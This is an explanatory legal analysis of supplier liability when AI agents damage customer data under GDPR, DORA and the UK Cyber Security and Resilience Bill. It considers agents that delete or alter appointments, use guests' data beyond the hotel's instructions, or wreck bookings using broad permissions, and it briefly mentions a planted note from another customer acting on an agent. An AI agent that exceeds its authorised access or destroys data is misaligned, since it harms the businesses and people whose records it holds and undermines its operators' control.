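The EU's **General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)** protects information about identifiable people, and the UK has kept a very similar version. Under the GDPR, the hotel is a controller because it decides why and how to use its guests' data, and the supplier is a processor because it handles the data for the hotel. Under Article 28, the supplier may use the data only on the hotel's documented instructions. The supplier must also accept audits by the hotel and get the hotel's authorisation before passing the data to another processor.

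That last rule sometimes requires a supplier to disclose an agent. If the supplier wants to send guests' names to a new model company, it must first tell the hotel about the new processor and give the hotel a chance to object. But if the model comes from the cloud company that already hosts the database, there may be no new processor to disclose. Article 28 also doesn't specifically require notice when the supplier gives an existing agent wider permissions.

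Article 33 requires the supplier to tell the hotel about a personal data breach "without undue delay", but sets no fixed number of hours. The hotel then has 72 hours from learning of the breach to report it to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

A breach doesn't require an attacker, because the definition includes accidental loss, destruction and alteration. If the agent deleted a dental practice's appointments because nobody had limited its access, that would normally count as a breach. Changing a single date to the wrong one is a less clear case, because the definition also requires a breach of security, and the supplier could argue that an authorised program had only made a mistake. Deleting room prices would not count, because they are not information about a person.

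If the supplier's agent uses guests' data for something the hotel never asked for, the supplier has gone beyond its instructions. A processor that decides for itself why and how to use data takes on a controller's duties for that use. Blaming the agent for the decision seems a weak defence, because the supplier chose to let a program make such decisions.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm is fully responsible for its own compliance, even when a supplier runs its technology. Contracts with technology suppliers must describe the service, guarantee access to the firm's data if the supplier fails, require the supplier to help during incidents, and allow the firm to end the contract in certain cases. If the service supports a critical or important function, the firm must also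 have the right to inspect the supplier, and the supplier must report developments that could seriously affect the service.

DORA's definition of an incident covers unplanned events that compromise the security of systems and harm data or services, so an agent's error can qualify even when no attacker is involved. The financial firm must report major incidents to the authorities and therefore needs prompt information from its supplier. EU authorities directly oversee only the technology suppliers they designate as critical.

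DORA gives a hotel no rights, but the hotel could copy some of these terms into its own contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a newer EU law on the security of digital products applies alongside DORA, so some companies may have to report the same incident under both. A single point for reporting incidents under several EU laws was still a proposal in late November 2026.

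The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend 2018 regulations to medium and large managed service providers. The UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025) defines a managed service as the ongoing management of a customer's IT systems by someone who connects to them or otherwise has access. A company that runs a hotel's computers remotely would be covered if it is medium-sized or large, whether or not it uses an AI agent.

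A company that sells software as a product would not. Online booking software might count as a cloud computing service, which the 2018 regulations already cover, though they exempt small companies. Under the Bill, regulators could designate even a small supplier as critical. This power is meant for cases like the attack on a pathology supplier in June 2024, which led to more than 11,000 postponed NHS appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death. Regulators are unlikely to designate a supplier of booking software to driving schools.

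The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* says the 2018 regulations take an "all-hazards" approach that includes human error and equipment failure. It doesn't mention errors by AI agents, but there is no obvious reason to exclude them. The government's *Incident reporting* (2025) makes the duty to report depend on an incident's effects. But the official descriptions are mostly about attacks, and the government has not yet set the thresholds for a significant impact.

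Providers would have to notify their regulator within 24 hours and send a full report within 72. They would not have to identify and warn the affected customers until after the full report. Klue's attacker copied millions of records in about a day, so a customer that relied on this legal deadline could get the warning far too late. The customer's contract should require an earlier warning.

The Bill's treatment of AI has changed since February, when the minister Kanishka Narayan rejected amendments that would have required companies to report AI's role in an incident. He called the Bill "technology-agnostic" in that debate, which is recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). On 19 October the government proposed its own AI amendment, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

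Miller reports that the new clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent causes an incident, but objects that a company cannot lose oversight it never had. Near misses would be reported voluntarily, if at all. When asked in the Commons for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to answer in writing. It is unclear whether the clause would cover an agent that wrecks 200 customers' bookings while using only the permissions its supplier gave it, because the supplier could say that it never lost control.

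Critics disagree about whether the government is asking too much of AI developers or too little. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objects that a developer could become a critical supplier because an energy company uses its model, and that Parliament has had little time to examine the clause. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, worried that reporting duties might apply only to the "victims" of incidents and not to AI companies.

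The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to look at the Bill again on 7 December. Even after it becomes law, the duties on managed service providers and the reporting rules will need further legislation before they take effect.

### Who should pay?

The argument for making the supplier pay is that it chose how much authority the agent had. It decided to use one account for all 200 customers, and no customer could see or change that decision. It was also the only party that could have prevented the whole failure at a reasonable cost, because a hotel that narrows its own token does not protect the other 199 customers.

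A commentary in SC Media says responsibility will return to those who "designed, deployed, and operated" the agent. It expects customers, insurers and courts to ask who authorised the agent, whether the risk was foreseeable and how quickly the company could stop it. In an early example from 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small consumer claim about wrong information, so it is only a rough guide to a dispute between businesses over deleted data.

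The supplier can argue that the customer granted the connection. A hotel may have chosen a key with unlimited refunds because it was quicker to set up, or connected its customer records for a feature it never used. Context.ai made a similar point about Vercel's settings. Customers also benefit when a supplier uses an agent to repair bookings faster or more cheaply, and they may have accepted the cap on liability for a lower price.

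The supplier's defence that the customer agreed to the access is stronger when the customer had a real choice. If the supplier offered a hotel a key limited to deposits and the hotel insisted on full access, it seems fair for the hotel to bear some of the loss. If the software works only with full access, clicking "allow" is weak evidence of which risks the hotel accepted. The hotel should also bear losses it could have prevented after a clear warning, such as refunds an intruder makes a week after the supplier told the hotel to revoke a key.

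The supplier's defence that the customer consented is weakest when the harm comes through the supplier's own database. A dental practice that agreed to store its appointments there did not agree to let a hotel's typing error or another customer's planted note affect those appointments.

Patients and guests did not agree to any of these arrangements. Under the GDPR, they can claim compensation from the practice or the supplier if that company is responsible for the damage. If both are responsible, either may have to pay the full amount and then recover the other's share. A liability cap in the contract between the two companies does not bind the patients.

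Customers may find it harder to claim against companies further up the chain. The rental businesses that lost their reservations were customers of PocketOS, not of Cursor or Railway. Such a business would normally claim against its own supplier, which would then have to pursue the agent's maker or the hosting company under separate contracts with their own liability caps. If those caps are low, the supplier can end up paying for other companies' mistakes as well as its own, which gives it another reason to limit what the agent can access.
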